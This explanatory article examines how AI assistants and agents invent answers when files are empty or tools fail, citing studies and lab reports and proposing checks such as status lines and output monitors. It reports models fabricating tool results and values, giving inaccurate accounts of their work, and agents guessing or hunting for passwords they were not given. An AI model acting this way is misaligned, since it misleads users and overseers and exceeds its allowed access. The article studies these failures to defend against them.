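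Anthropic has run similar tests with 500 prompts that need unavailable tools and 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the tool prompts and 93.8% of the prompts with missing content. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so on 26.0% of the tool prompts. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result.

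Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs. This finding comes from simulated scenarios scored by another model. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They do not measure how often users encounter the problem.

### Whether a model can tell what it is missing

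An assistant could prevent many of these errors if it could predict when a missing file would change its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested this ability in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For example, a model received a film's plot summary without the poster and named the film's genres. It also predicted the answer it would give with the poster and stated whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then gave it both the summary and the poster and compared its new answer with its first answer.

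The researchers used four tasks and withheld each of the two inputs in turn, which gave 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In 78 of them, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted, and in the other two, no answers changed. The table gives the median share of answers that changed.

| Task | The two inputs | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a film's genres | Plot summary, poster | 70.1% |
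| Finding the maximum flow through a network | Text, picture | 34.4% |
| Answering questions about a driving scene | Two sets of three camera views | 28.7% |
| Deciding whether a function is even or odd | Text, picture | 7.4% |

The median predicted share was never above 9.6%, and it was zero for both mathematical tasks. Those two tasks need a different interpretation because the text and the picture contained the same information. A prediction of no change therefore followed from the evidence, but it overestimated how consistently the model could read the two formats.

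The film and driving tasks are closer to a failed upload. The film figure may exaggerate the problem, because adding one genre to a list of three counts as a changed answer. The driving task had only 55 questions.

The researchers also told the models in the prompt that they could repeat an answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two models, the median predicted change on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. In 52 of 64 combinations with reworded prompts, the actual change was still larger than predicted, and in 4 it was smaller.

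When a model flagged its input as insufficient, it was often right, but it missed most of the cases in which the answer later changed. Developers can therefore take such a warning seriously, but they can't assume the input is sufficient when no warning appears.

### Agents that invent tool results

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, includes a case from CrewAI, a framework for building agents. An agent returned what looked like web search results, but the search tool had never run and the language model had written the results itself.

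Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often an agent misreports a failed tool call. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made the tool return something unusable. They called a response dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the prompt included a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's result, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest.

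The rate of dishonest responses depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. It was 0% when the tool returned an error status, 8.1% when the tool returned "ok" with an empty result, and 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The last figure may overstate the problem, because it includes responses that only repeat the unusable text. A balance of "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to mislead a person, though it might mislead a program.

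Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on multi-step tasks using real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with deliberate faults, the agents stated a wrong final answer as fact in 6% to 26% of cases. They mostly reported the failure honestly when they were denied access outright, but fabricated information in up to 38% of runs when tools returned only part of the data.

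Sethi's results seem to contradict this, since only 3.5% of responses to cut-off results were dishonest. The rate was probably low because Sethi's tool cut off the result before the requested value, which made the gap obvious. An agent that receives only half the rows from a database can still calculate a plausible but wrong total.

### One empty file, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise October's customer complaints and email the summary to the sales team.

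1. The agent requests an export from the complaints database. The connection drops just after the export program creates the file, which leaves a file of zero bytes.
2. The agent's file reader opens the file and returns the status "ok" with no text.
3. The agent sends this empty text to a language model, with an instruction to list the main complaints in the text below.
4. The instruction implies that there are complaints, so the model lists some common ones, such as late deliveries and slow refunds.
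5. The agent emails the list. The sales team has no reason to open the file.

The simplest check belongs in step 2, where the file reader can return an error instead of "ok" when a file contains no bytes. Sethi's results suggest that the model would then nearly always report the failure. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of change for future work but have not tested it.

Another check fits between steps 4 and 5. The developer can require the model to begin its response with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and have ordinary software block the email unless the line reads OK. The software should also block responses that omit the line, because almost half of those responses in Sethi's tests were fabrications. After the email is sent, only someone who compares it with the file will find the mistake.

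A file can also be unsuitable without being empty:

| Contents of the file | Right response | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Report that the export failed | File size |
| Column headings but no rows | Report no complaints, if the export finished | The export program's status |
| 40 of 400 complaints | Report that the file is incomplete | The database's own row count |
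| September's complaints | Request October's | The dates in the file |

The second row has no equivalent in the imaging examples, because an empty search result is often correct, while a blank X-ray never is. An agent that treated every empty result as a failure would keep retrying searches that had worked.

### Checking the input separately

Four practices from medical imaging might help with such failures: checking the input separately from answering, making "no usable input" a permitted and rewarded output, testing with inputs removed or swapped, and reporting rejection rates alongside accuracy.

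Separate checks are harder to design for an assistant because it has no fixed list of valid inputs. A bone-age program needs an X-ray of a left hand, so it should reject a photograph of a flower. An assistant can use the same photograph to answer "What plant is this?" but not "Is this wrist broken?" Even an all-black photograph is useful if the user wants to know whether a camera is faulty.

Sethi and colleagues define validity relative to the question. For a question $q$ and a tool result $z$,

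$$V_q(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \text{ contains valid, usable data for } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A detector that uses only $z$ cannot calculate this. "Out-of-distribution" is also hard to define for a model trained on a very wide range of material and expected to handle new kinds of file. A detector that flagged unfamiliar files would probably hold back many that the assistant could read well.

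A check that took the question into account would need much of the assistant's own understanding and could make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone can build a general detector of wrong files. That reason does not apply to missing, empty or truncated files, because software can count attachments and bytes without understanding the question.

A check can also help without blocking anything. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared an agent's work with the tools' actual outputs and sent the agent feedback on what to correct. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, which still leaves the monitor far from sufficient.

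Unlike a bone-age program, an assistant can describe the problem and ask for the file again. A user who reads "The photo is completely black, please resend it" can respond in seconds, so a chat assistant can tolerate more false alarms than a hospital's detector. But an agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so a false alarm may stop the job until morning.

### Permitting and rewarding "no usable input"

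Sethi and colleagues found that telling a model to check a tool's result reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 6.5%. Also requiring a status line, which gave the model something to report if the check failed, reduced them to 0.9%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined told the model what to do when a tool fails.

Strict output formats can include an option for reporting that the expected input is missing. A developer who needs an integer from a chart can ask for "an integer, or NONE if there is no chart" and write the receiving program to accept both.

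As with medical models, rewarding a model for reporting unreadable inputs may teach it to do so too often, since reporting that a 200-page contract is unreadable takes much less work than reading it. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.4 Thinking included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company tests for, after it found the behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Developers can also accidentally reward guessing. Some of Anthropic's training tasks gave an agent a login screen but no password, which encouraged it to try common ones such as "admin123". In a later test without passwords, every Claude model in production tried to guess or find login details in every task. The company found that about half of its training environments for computer use encouraged cheating or made it possible, and temporarily removed those environments. A password is an input too, and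 an agent that lacks one should normally ask the user for it.

### Removing and swapping inputs

Removal tests take little work, since OpenAI only had to run an existing benchmark without its images. Javadov's results are a good reason to run them, because asking a model what it needs is a poor substitute.

An assistant's answer may rightly stay the same when a file is removed. If a user attaches a map of France and asks for the capital, the answer is Paris with or without the map. A changed answer also does not prove that the model used the file properly. In Javadov's mathematical tasks, adding the text version changed up to 82% of a model's answers, although the text contained no new information. The tester therefore has to know in advance which answers should change.

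Testers can often tell whether an assistant has used a file by swapping it for another. For example, a tester can ask for the total of an invoice for $4,180, then repeat the request with an invoice for $950. If the assistant still answers $4,180, it has not used the second file. This method works for names, dates and amounts in almost any document, but less well for judgments, because "no unusual clauses" may be the right answer for two different contracts.

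### Counting rejected inputs

Every tool result in Sethi's benchmark was unusable, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, and 100 of them fail in the same mix of ways as in the benchmark. The status line would prevent about 13 dishonest responses. If it also made the agent reject 0.5% of the 9,900 good results, it would cause about 50 false reports of failure. That might be acceptable if each false report leads only to a quick retry, but a developer cannot judge without knowing how often the agent rejects good results.

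A single rejection rate for a whole assistant would mean little, because the rate depends on what people ask. An assistant may also answer part of a question or ask for clarification, which is neither a full answer nor a rejection. A serious fault can also go unnoticed in an average over ordinary use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's estimate of deceptive responses in production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while the rate of deceptive responses to questions about missing charts rose sharply.

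Laboratories could avoid this by publishing separate results for charts, documents, web searches and other common inputs. For each type, they would test the same requests with a good file and with a missing or unusable one, and count both invented answers and good files wrongly rejected.
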